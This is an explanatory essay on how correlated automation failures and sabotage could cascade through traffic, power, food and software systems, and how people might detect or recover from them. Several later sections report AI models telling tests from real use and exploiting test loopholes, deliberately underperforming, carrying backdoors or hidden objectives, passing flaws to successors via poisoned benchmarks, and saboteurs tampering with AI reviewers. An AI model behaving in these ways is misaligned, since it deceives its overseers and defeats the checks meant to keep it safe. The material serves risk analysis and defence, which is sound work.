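A road with several lanes becomes impassable when there is a stopped car in every lane and the cars are too close together for another to weave between them. For a road of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, the probability of a complete blockage is about

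1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ),

where s is the gap that another car needs to get through, about 14 metres. The part raised to the power ℓ − 1 is the probability that one particular set of cars, with one in each lane, lines up closely enough to block the road. The outer exponent is the number of such sets. Six stopped cars per lane on a kilometre of two-lane road give a 64 per cent chance of a blockage. With three lanes the chance is only 15 per cent, but at thirteen cars per lane it rises to about 82 per cent. A single stopped car always blocks a road with one lane.

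Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street on a map of Manhattan and checked which junctions drivers could still reach. At about thirteen stopped cars per kilometre per lane, the street network broke into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. The network held together with fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars in the whole borough, although in one simulation 2,500 cars closed over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. According to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), disabling 10 per cent of all cars at rush hour, or 20 per cent in intermediate daytime traffic, would delay emergency vehicles even though traffic could still inch along.

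The four largest carmakers each accounted for about 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have an over 40 per cent chance of fragmenting the city, rising to over 95 per cent with two makers. If the cars instead used 20 separate communication networks, an intruder in one of them would have less than a 10 per cent chance of fragmenting the city.

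Nobody has seen this happen. Vivek and colleagues note that New York's records show at most about 30 traffic accidents at once, far fewer than this would take. In their model, each car stays where it stopped, but in reality people might push some aside or tow them away. The model counts unreachable junctions but does not estimate deaths. A city with blocked streets is in serious trouble if it also has a fire or an epidemic, but most residents could walk to a hospital or carry food home for a few days.

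### Two robotaxi failures

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. AP reports that police blamed a "system malfunction". One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger got out alone. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that others were stranded on an expressway, and mentions minor collisions but no injuries. According to Reuters (2026), the cause was still under investigation the next day.

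San Francisco had a worse failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and put out the traffic lights. Waymo, which runs the city's largest driverless taxi service, had programmed its cars to take turns with other drivers at junctions where the signals were dark. Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that this works at an isolated junction, but that with so many signals out, cars stood still at the same junctions. So many cars asked for help at once that they overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation. Emergency dispatchers telephoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line.

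SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is probably the number of stoppages rather than cars, because Jacobs puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. People had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand.

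Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. They also got in the way of firefighters heading for two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. The blackout had stopped the cars, which then slowed the response to the fire that caused it. That delay was only a few minutes, but the same kind of loop can do much more damage when two large networks cannot work without each other.

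### Cascades between networks

On 28 September 2003, a blackout spread across almost all of Italy. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues describe how power station shutdowns disabled communication equipment, which caused more power stations to fail. This is a cascading failure, which spreads because other systems depend on the one that failed. A common-mode failure can disable many systems without such dependencies, because they are all directly exposed to the same cause.

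Buldyrev and colleagues built a simple model of the process. It has two networks of equal size, say power stations and communication hubs. Every station needs one particular hub to work, and that hub needs the same station. The cascade runs as follows:

1. Some fraction of the power stations fails.
2. Every hub that needed one of those stations fails.
3. The communication network breaks into pieces. Only hubs in the largest piece keep working.
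4. Stations that relied on the other hubs fail, which breaks up the power network further.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until nothing more fails.

If people place the links within each network at random, with k links per station or hub on average, the fraction S of each network that survives satisfies

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²,

where p is the fraction of stations that came through the first failure. For a single network that depends on nothing else, the bracket is not squared. The square makes a large difference. A single network keeps a connected core as long as p is above 1/k, whereas two interdependent networks need p to be above about 2.46/k.

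When k = 4, a single network can lose almost 75 per cent of its stations before its connected core vanishes, and the core shrinks gradually as stations are lost. If two interdependent networks lose 38 per cent of the stations at the start, about 37 per cent of each network still works at the end. If they lose 39 per cent, nothing survives. An operator who had seen the system withstand larger and larger failures would get little warning that a slightly larger one would destroy it.

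Real networks are less fragile than this. Telephone exchanges have batteries, many power stations can run for a while without instructions, and engineers do not place links at random. Parshani and colleagues showed in a follow-up paper the same year that when fewer stations and hubs depend on each other, the networks fail gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. Automation may increase this dependence. A pump that a worker could once start by hand depends entirely on the communication network after the worker and the handle are removed.

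The model also gives only the fraction that fails, not how long the failure lasts, and Italy had most of its power back within a day. A cascade can explain how one person's change might reach services that person never touched, but whether it kills many people depends on how quickly those services are repaired.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that societies drift towards this kind of danger. Bostrom's black ball is a single invention, and Manheim adds the possibility that harmless, useful inventions accumulate until society as a whole becomes fragile. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the possibility of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

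He starts with systems that need every one of their parts. If each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the probability that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If a system needs all of its hundred parts, and each independently fails one year in a hundred, the system will stop in about 63 per cent of years. Farming used to need a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often get help from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips, spare parts and software on distant servers. Manheim suggests that if the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in store or what to order.

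Going back is hard because people scrap old machines, and old skills disappear when workers retire. Companies also spend less on resilience than would be best for society. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to prevent the further damage its failure would do to others. Moderate spending on safety might even make matters worse, because rarer failures give people time to build larger and more complicated systems before the next failure.

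Manheim names assumptions that the hypothesis depends on. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep trading resilience for efficiency. Economic growth must not create so much wealth that everyone can afford spare capacity. Weaknesses must also stay hard to find, since engineers could otherwise fix them one at a time. Collapse also requires that failures spread from system to system or share a single cause. His best example of a hidden shared cause is the closure of a Japanese factory after the 2011 tsunami. Carmakers had several suppliers of metallic paint, but every supplier bought a pigment from that factory.

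The formula overstates the case because it leaves out spares. If each of the hundred parts had a spare that failed independently, the system would stop in only about 1 per cent of years. Long supply chains have also helped reduce deaths from famine. Famine has killed a far smaller share of the world's population in recent decades than it did in the early twentieth century, partly because a country with a bad harvest can buy from a country with a good one. This protection works as long as harvests and factories fail at different times, but a saboteur who found a shared cause of failure could make them fail together.

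Manheim points out that two of Bostrom's remedies, preventive policing and a narrower range of human motives, would not reduce fragility, because a storm or a software fault could also cause the shock. If he is right, a lone saboteur is only one of many possible triggers, and removing every such person would leave most of the danger in place.

### How long stocks last

By the timing condition, mass death follows when finding and repairing a fault (D + R) takes longer than the stocks last (S). The value of S varies enormously from one necessity to another:

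| What runs out | Rough time it lasts |
|---|---|
| Battery of a home oxygen machine | Hours |
| Water in a town's tanks and towers | One or two days |
| Fuel for a hospital's generators | A few days |
| Food in shops and kitchens | One or two weeks |
| The world's grain stocks, if people could move them | Three to four months |

These are typical values, and some towns and households hold much more. Once supplies run out, people can survive about three days without water and several weeks without food.

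R is harder to estimate, because one repair may have to wait for another. If the power is off for ten days and the waterworks then needs three more to refill and disinfect its pipes, there is no tap water for thirteen days. If the waterworks also needs chemicals that come by rail, and the railway needs power, the wait is longer still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a project to protect small American utilities, lists the services that life depends on most directly, including electricity, water, medical care, food, railways, pipelines and telecommunications. One of the project's working groups set out to map how these services depend on one another. Its results are due after the project ends in December 2026.

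The rule gives the point at which people in general begin to die, but some die much earlier. Let F(t) be the share of the population who cannot live for t days without a service. In a population of N people, the number of deaths is then roughly

N × F(D + R).

For electricity, F is slightly above zero after a few hours because of people on ventilators. It rises a little over the following days as dialysis patients miss treatment, then much more steeply if the water supply fails. Past outages provide evidence only about the beginning of this curve.

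### Deaths in past outages

Power cuts rarely appear on death certificates, so researchers estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would normally expect. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City during the blackout of August 2003, which lasted a day or two.

In February 2021, a deep freeze in Texas caused power stations and gas wells to fail. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for several days. The failures partly reinforced each other, because many gas facilities needed electricity and many power stations needed gas. The state counted 246 deaths, about two thirds from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by analysing excess deaths. The grid operator later said the whole Texas grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that might have taken weeks or months to repair.

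Hurricane Maria did more lasting damage when it struck Puerto Rico in September 2017. It destroyed much of the power grid, and crews took about eleven months to reconnect the last customers. The official death toll was 64 until August 2018, when the government adopted an estimate by George Washington University researchers of 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months. Kishore and colleagues (2018) had earlier used a household survey to estimate 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a range of about 800 to 8,500. The surveyed households went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water, and respondents attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

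| Event | Population | Excess deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | about 90 | 0.001% |
| Texas, 2021 | 29 million | about 700 | 0.002% |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | about 3,000 | 0.09% |

The weather killed some of these people directly, so the shares overstate the effect of the outages alone. But the shares would probably have been higher without so much help. Ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and generators to Puerto Rico from a mainland that still had power, and well over 100,000 people left the island.

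If the whole world suffered Puerto Rico's death rate, about 7 million people would die. That would pass the lowest threshold for a catastrophe, but killing 10 per cent of humanity would take a rate more than a hundred times higher. The death rate in a worldwide failure might well be higher than Puerto Rico's, because no unaffected mainland could send ships. No past outage comes close to a worldwide failure, so the rest of the argument relies on models.

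### Harvests after a worldwide loss of infrastructure

For most people who got through the first weeks, survival would depend on food stocks. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how harvests would change if the world lost its electrical infrastructure, and with it the industry that makes fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. It uses a statistical model that relates yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat to how much of these inputs farmers use in different places.

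In the first year, with farmers rationing their remaining supplies, yields fell by between 15 and 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once these ran out, yields fell by between 35 and 48 per cent. Maize yields fell most and soya yields least. Losses were greatest where farming was most industrialised, including much of Europe, where they reached about 75 per cent. Farmers who already used little fertiliser and few machines lost much less.

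A halved harvest could still feed more than half the population. Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people eat only about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly. Animals eat another 36 per cent, and most of the rest becomes fuel. If yields fell by 48 per cent and people ate everything that remained, they would have almost as many crop calories as they now eat directly, though much less meat and milk. They would have to slaughter most of their livestock within months and move grain from the regions that grew it to the cities without the lorries, ports and computers now used to transport it.

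The model covers the harvest but not its transport, and it probably leaves out some ways farmers would adapt, such as planting different crops. It also assumes the infrastructure is gone, whatever the cause. Moersdorf and colleagues list cyberattacks as a possible cause, along with solar storms and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, but they don't show that an attacker could keep the world's infrastructure down for a year.

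### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

Warnings about the power grid often include the claim that a year-long national blackout would kill 90 per cent of Americans, or about 300 million people. The figure goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008 on electromagnetic pulses, the bursts of energy from high-altitude nuclear explosions that can damage electrical equipment. Roscoe Bartlett, a member of Congress, described a forthcoming novel in which about nine tenths of the population were dead a year after such an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on the subject, thought it was in the correct range. He reasoned that without modern technology the country could support only about as many people as it had in its rural past. Later witnesses and newspaper articles repeated the figure, often presenting it as a finding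 of the commission.

The number is not based on any calculation of water, food or disease. The comparison with the past is also doubtful. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more, and Americans today have better seeds, far more cleared farmland and large grain stores.

A rough calculation suggests, however, that in principle nobody in the United States would have to starve. American farmers grow about 1.3 tonnes of cereals a year for each resident, mostly maize for animals, fuel and export, and a person can live on about a quarter of a tonne. If the harvest fell by 75 per cent, the worst regional loss in Moersdorf and colleagues' model, about a third of a tonne would remain for each person.

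If the whole United States had no electricity for a year and no help came from abroad, it seems quite possible that tens of millions of people or more would die. Grain in Iowa can't feed people in Phoenix if the trains don't run, and people in a desert city without water pumps would be in danger long before the next harvest. Sewage would contaminate drinking water, and people who need insulin would run out of it. Nobody has a good basis for choosing between a death rate of 10 per cent and one of 90 per cent.

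The weaker part of the claim is that the outage would last a year. An electromagnetic pulse might burn out many large transformers at once, and manufacturers can take more than a year to replace them. Sabotaging the software would leave most transformers intact, unless the attack also made the equipment destroy itself. If the transformers survived, crews could restore the grid part by part, supplying waterworks and hospitals first. The death toll would approach 90 per cent only if crews failed nearly everywhere for months. That depends on whether enough people still know how to restart the machines without the software.

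### From collapse to extinction

If 90 per cent of people worldwide died, about 800 million would be left, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. If 99.9 per cent died, 8 million would be left. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting human extinction has to explain why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. A loss of infrastructure explains why some interventions would fail, but it does little to explain why a farmer who has never had mains water would die.

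People who grow their own food, fetch their own water and repair their own tools are the least exposed to a failure of automation. Around two billion people live on small farms, many of which provide at least part of their owners' food. For these families, S resets with each harvest. They would lose medicines, tools and the chance to buy food in a bad year, and hungry people from the cities might overrun some of their farms. But they live on several continents, and no single shortage would reach them all.

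A collapse could set off other disasters. Governments with nuclear weapons might go to war over the remaining resources, or because they blamed one another for the attack. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, as soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Such a war would be far worse than any outage but would still leave survivors. Nuclear reactors that lost cooling could contaminate whole regions, but not the whole planet.

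Extinction might also come slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce, which would doom humanity while people were still alive. Small isolated groups can die out over generations through inbreeding, accidents or a run of bad harvests. If a thousand such groups survived the collapse, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 1 in 23,000.

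The fates of these groups would not be independent if something continued to act against all of them. A released AI system could do this if it kept looking for survivors and could keep itself running after industry collapsed.

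## Whether people can check what automated systems are doing

People may find a harmful change before it takes effect by reviewing code or testing a model. Otherwise they find out when services fail, and engineers then have to look for the cause. Even when a failure is as obvious as a national blackout, its cause can take time to find. Staff in Maroochy saw their pumps malfunction but took weeks to realise that a person was responsible. In the timing condition, D includes this delay.

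Checking automated systems will probably get harder as automation grows, for four reasons. Machines may produce more work than people can read, and act faster than people can react. Many will run on AI models too complex for anyone to understand in detail. People will therefore rely on software for checking, and a saboteur may have compromised that software too. Most of the evidence comes from programming and financial trading, which automated early.

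### More changes than people can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on spending for AI coding tools, so its results probably exceed what a typical company would achieve.

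The developers started using AI at different times. Researchers compared each developer's output before and after, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. By April 2026 the average developer proposed 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Developers chose when to start, so it is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused.

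With more developers active as well, the company produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Software took over much of the work:

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

If each reviewer had kept to the old pace, people would have reviewed only about 43 per cent of the changes. They reviewed 68 per cent because each person handled about twice as many changes as before, mostly by approving more of them without comment. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that drew a written comment rose by about two thirds, so people were examining more code than before but a much smaller share of the total.

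He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in code quality, but caution that their measures miss many defects. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if the thinner reviews had let through much more bad code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The finding is less reassuring about sabotage, because people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it. By this measure, the XZ Utils backdoor would have looked like a success for the five weeks before Freund noticed his slow logins.

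Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Review rates fell below 30 per cent for what the paper calls "fleet operators", who apparently each run many AI agents, but their changes had received relatively little review even before such agents came into use.

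*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, most changes made by a person together with AI received no explicit review. Projects accepted changes from people with little stake in the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than changes from core members. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account spent more than two years winning a maintainer's trust before attacking. If projects now accept strangers' work more readily, a similar attack may take less time.

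### Faster than people can react

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of how this began. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Trading in the contract rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and a program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells proportionally faster as volume rises.

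The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within milliseconds, did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower investors. Across the wider market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

The fall in the E-mini ended after an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such pauses because they give traders time to return with offers.

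In June 2010 the SEC, which oversees American securities markets, approved a pause in trading for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10 per cent or more in five minutes. In 2012 it approved a mechanism that prevents trades outside a price band, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. The band was 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes for heavily traded shares and 10 per cent for others, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent to 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The old thresholds had been too high to stop trading during the flash crash, WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports.

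These circuit breakers can make matters worse. On 24 August 2015, the E-mini had already fallen to its 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Research Note* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that safeguards then kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds from trading at the opening. The funds themselves also trade like shares, and without prices for the shares they held, their own prices plunged, which set off 1,278 more halts.

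A circuit breaker works even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. It suits a stock market because trouble shows up in prices and a short pause does little harm. Water plants and hospitals cannot safely stop, and a saboteur might trip the breakers to shut them down. In the Iberian blackout, generators disconnected to avoid damage, which made the collapse worse.

Even people who notice a fault immediately may not find its cause in time. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on most of its servers but missed one, which sent millions of unintended orders. Staff then removed the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

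### Models too complex to read

A programmer can, in principle, read every line of an ordinary program, but no one can tell what an AI model will do by reading its billions of weights, so developers rely heavily on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that these tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in how the test works. A developer could therefore release a model to the public without noticing that it has a dangerous ability.

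A backdoor is particularly hard to find by testing, because the tester does not know the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion a second would need about ten million years to try them all.

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will reveal. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, because finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector with all the weights and training data could not tell whether there was a backdoor. But the proof doesn't show that anyone could hide a destructive plan this well in a large language model. Later theoretical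 work showed that, for some simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it.

The backdoors that researchers plant often leave traces. In 2024 Anthropic tested a simple detector on models it had trained to misbehave when their input contained a trigger. The detector used the numbers the models compute internally while producing an answer, and it distinguished harmful from harmless responses almost perfectly. Such a detector could raise an alarm when a backdoor activates, but it does not find the backdoor beforehand. It is also unclear whether it would work on a backdoor designed to evade it.

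Anthropic ran an exercise in 2025 in which four teams searched a model for an objective that other researchers had hidden in it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only put questions to the model and did not find it. In a UK AI Security Institute exercise later that year, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training often brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that had not been hiding any, which made them look suspicious.

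Access to a model's weights and training data seems to help auditors a great deal, although it doesn't guarantee that they will find sabotage. A water company that rents an AI model over the internet has neither and must depend on the developer's audit. A saboteur who works for the developer may know what the auditors look for, or even be one of them.

### Thompson's corrupted compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the form that a computer runs. Programmers often use one version of a compiler to compile the next. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how someone could exploit this.

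Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, first altered the compiler's source code so that when the compiler translated the Unix login program, it would add a secret password that let him into any account. A colleague who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source.

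Anyone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler would corrupt both programs every time it compiled them. Recompiling from clean source would not help, because people would use the corrupted compiler to do it.

The trick works because a compiler can carry information that its source no longer contains. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer adds a new symbol to a compiler by writing the symbol's numerical code into the source once and compiling it. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the compiled version already translates the symbol into that number.

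Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves, however carefully they read its source. He added that an attacker could use other programs that process code, or even a processor's microcode, where an alteration would be even harder to detect.

### Wheeler's second compiler

For decades, nobody had a practical way to detect a corrupted compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed one from a short online post by Henry Spencer in 1998. Wheeler considered the danger realistic and could easily imagine one person carrying out the attack. He pointed out that many people write viruses that give them much less power than a corrupted compiler would.

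Wheeler's method uses an independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its published source code and T a compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the supplier claims to have used A's own source to build the compiler that produced A, the check has three steps:

1. Use T to compile S, which produces a new compiler, X.
2. Use X to compile S again, which produces Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

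If c(s, k) means the result of compiling source s with compiler k, then Y = c(S, c(S, T)).

X's code will normally differ from A's, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if both are faithful translations of S, they must produce the same output from the same source, just as two correct calculators give the same sum. Y will therefore be identical to A. If A contains a hidden alteration that reproduces itself, Y will lack it, and comparing the two will show a difference.

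Wheeler formally proved that the method works under certain assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler that contained a deliberate corruption. The independent compiler T can be slow and even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect the check. An attacker who knew which compiler the checkers would use could try to corrupt both compilers in a matching way, but would have to avoid being noticed.

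The method shows only that the executable matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source. It also requires a compiler that always produces identical output from the same input. Comparing released files with public source code can catch other attacks too. Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in the release files but not in the project's public code repository, so someone who compared the two could have found a reason to investigate.

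### When AI models train their successors

Companies use AI models to write training data, grade answers and write code for the next generation of models. A corrupted model might pass its corruption on, as Thompson's compiler did. This would closely resemble the experiment in which one model's number sequences gave another a preference for owls, because someone who read the training data would have found nothing about owls.

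The effect may be less general than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) says that Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in some of OpenAI's models, and that researchers have also found it in smaller, openly published ones, but that the second model only sometimes picks up the trait. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. If this is right, the result is less relevant to companies that train a successor in full.

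*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tests Thompson's idea on AI coding agents that rewrite parts of themselves and keep the versions that score best on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The researchers poisoned the benchmark. When agents could pass only by writing code with a planted flaw, the best-scoring agent later put the flaw into its code for 12 of 30 neutral tasks, and that code gave out a record marked secret that nobody had asked for. When agents could pass without the flaw, neither of the two models tested developed tools that added it by default. A person who controlled a widely used benchmark might therefore influence agents at many companies by making it reward flawed code.

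Training also passes on traits less reliably than compiling does. Thompson's corrupted compiler passed its flaw to every new version for as long as it recognised the compiler's source code. If a trait instead had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each round of training, its chance of surviving ten rounds would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A model that deliberately tried to preserve the trait could raise these odds, but this would require much more skill than repeating a flaw.

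An outsider who poisons the initial training data would probably struggle to plant sophisticated behavior in a model. Developers probably vet the data for later stages of training less strictly than the initial data, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), but most of this later data comes from private sources. A corrupted model that writes such data for its developer would already have the access that outsiders lack.

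Wheeler's check does not carry over directly to AI models. A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program, which are far too large for anyone to read in full. Two training runs also usually produce different weights, because small differences in the order of calculations add up. A developer could force two runs to match, though this would slow training. But if a different AI model wrote the training data for each run, the finished models would differ even if nobody had tampered with them, so an exact comparison could not detect tampering.

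Having an unrelated model write or filter the training data could still help. It would probably keep out hidden traits like the preference for owls, which generally pass only between models with the same base. However, unrelated models would have to remain available, and companies may prefer their own because they know them better or do not want to share their data.

### Cheaper checks, formal proof and AI reviewers

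Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer might need years to find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number, but it can multiply them in an instant to confirm the answer. Likewise, a food company might struggle to devise a delivery schedule that supplies every shop with the fewest lorries, but it could easily confirm that the schedule includes every shop. If most automated work is like this, a few people could supervise a great deal of it.

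The argument holds only if the checker knows what to look for. A checker can easily confirm that a program delivers food to every shop, but it is much harder to confirm that the program will never do anything else. Making code easier to write did not make it quicker to review in the study of 802 developers, where AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after allowing for their size.

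Random checks would catch a person who needed many harmful changes. If reviewers carefully examine a fraction c of all changes, chosen at random, and always recognise a harmful one, the chance that they catch at least one of k harmful changes is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

If random checks caught each harmful change 21 per cent of the time, matching the share of changes that drew a written comment in the study, they would catch someone who needed ten harmful changes about 91 per cent of the time, but someone who needed only one just 21 per cent of the time. Random checks are therefore weakest against a single change that reaches millions of machines. A company could have people review every such change.

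Formal proof can rule out some kinds of harmful behaviour. The programmer states in mathematical terms what a program must or must not do, then writes a proof that it complies. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so the proof can be trusted even if the person who wrote it was careless or malicious.

In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, after about 20 person-years of work. At the same rate, a proof for the roughly 6.5 million lines at the company in the study of 802 developers would take about 15,000 person-years. If AI did 99 per cent of the work, 150 person-years would remain, a large but manageable project. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted in late 2025 that AI would bring formal proof into ordinary programming, because the proof checker rejects an AI's mistakes. Nobody has yet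 shown that AI can reduce the work that much for large, messy systems.

A proof also protects people only against what someone thought to forbid and could state precisely. Engineers can state precisely that a pump must never exceed a set pressure, but not that a robot must never harm anyone. The proof checker and the hardware must also be sound, which brings back Thompson's problem, although a proof checker can be small enough for several groups to write their own. Researchers can't yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave, but engineers could put a small proven program between the model and the pump to block dangerous commands, even if the model had a backdoor.

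AI systems could also check one another, faster and in greater volume than people can. The company's AI reviewers already covered more of its code than its people did, although He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate how well such reviewers work. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful change in a hundred gets past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what gets past the first, one in twenty does. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the true rate is likely to be higher than one in a hundred.

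The saboteur must also be unable to tamper with the reviewers. An employee who can alter both the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it could carry out the attack alone. Having another company run the reviewer would make this harder, but that company would need access to code and model weights that developers guard closely, and each additional copy of the weights would be another target for theft.

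## Whether people can take over when automation fails

Manual fallback is people's ability to keep a service going without its automation, perhaps at a lower level, until engineers repair the failed system. It can make R much shorter, because people may have enough water or power to stay alive long before the software works again. Christiano fears that society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, partly because too few people would still know how to do the work.

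### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who distrust human operators try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators end up watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge first claims that unused skills decay. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching the machine, an experienced operator may handle it like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell a fault in the plant from their own mistake. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

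Second, she claims that automation leaves people with the hardest cases. They take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but they also know less about the state of the plant. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise on real faults.

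Evidence from software gives some support to the second claim. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) analysed 189 incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75 per cent of them. This figure probably overstates how often automation needs help, because faults that a program fixes by itself seldom lead to incident reports.

### Pilots without the autopilot

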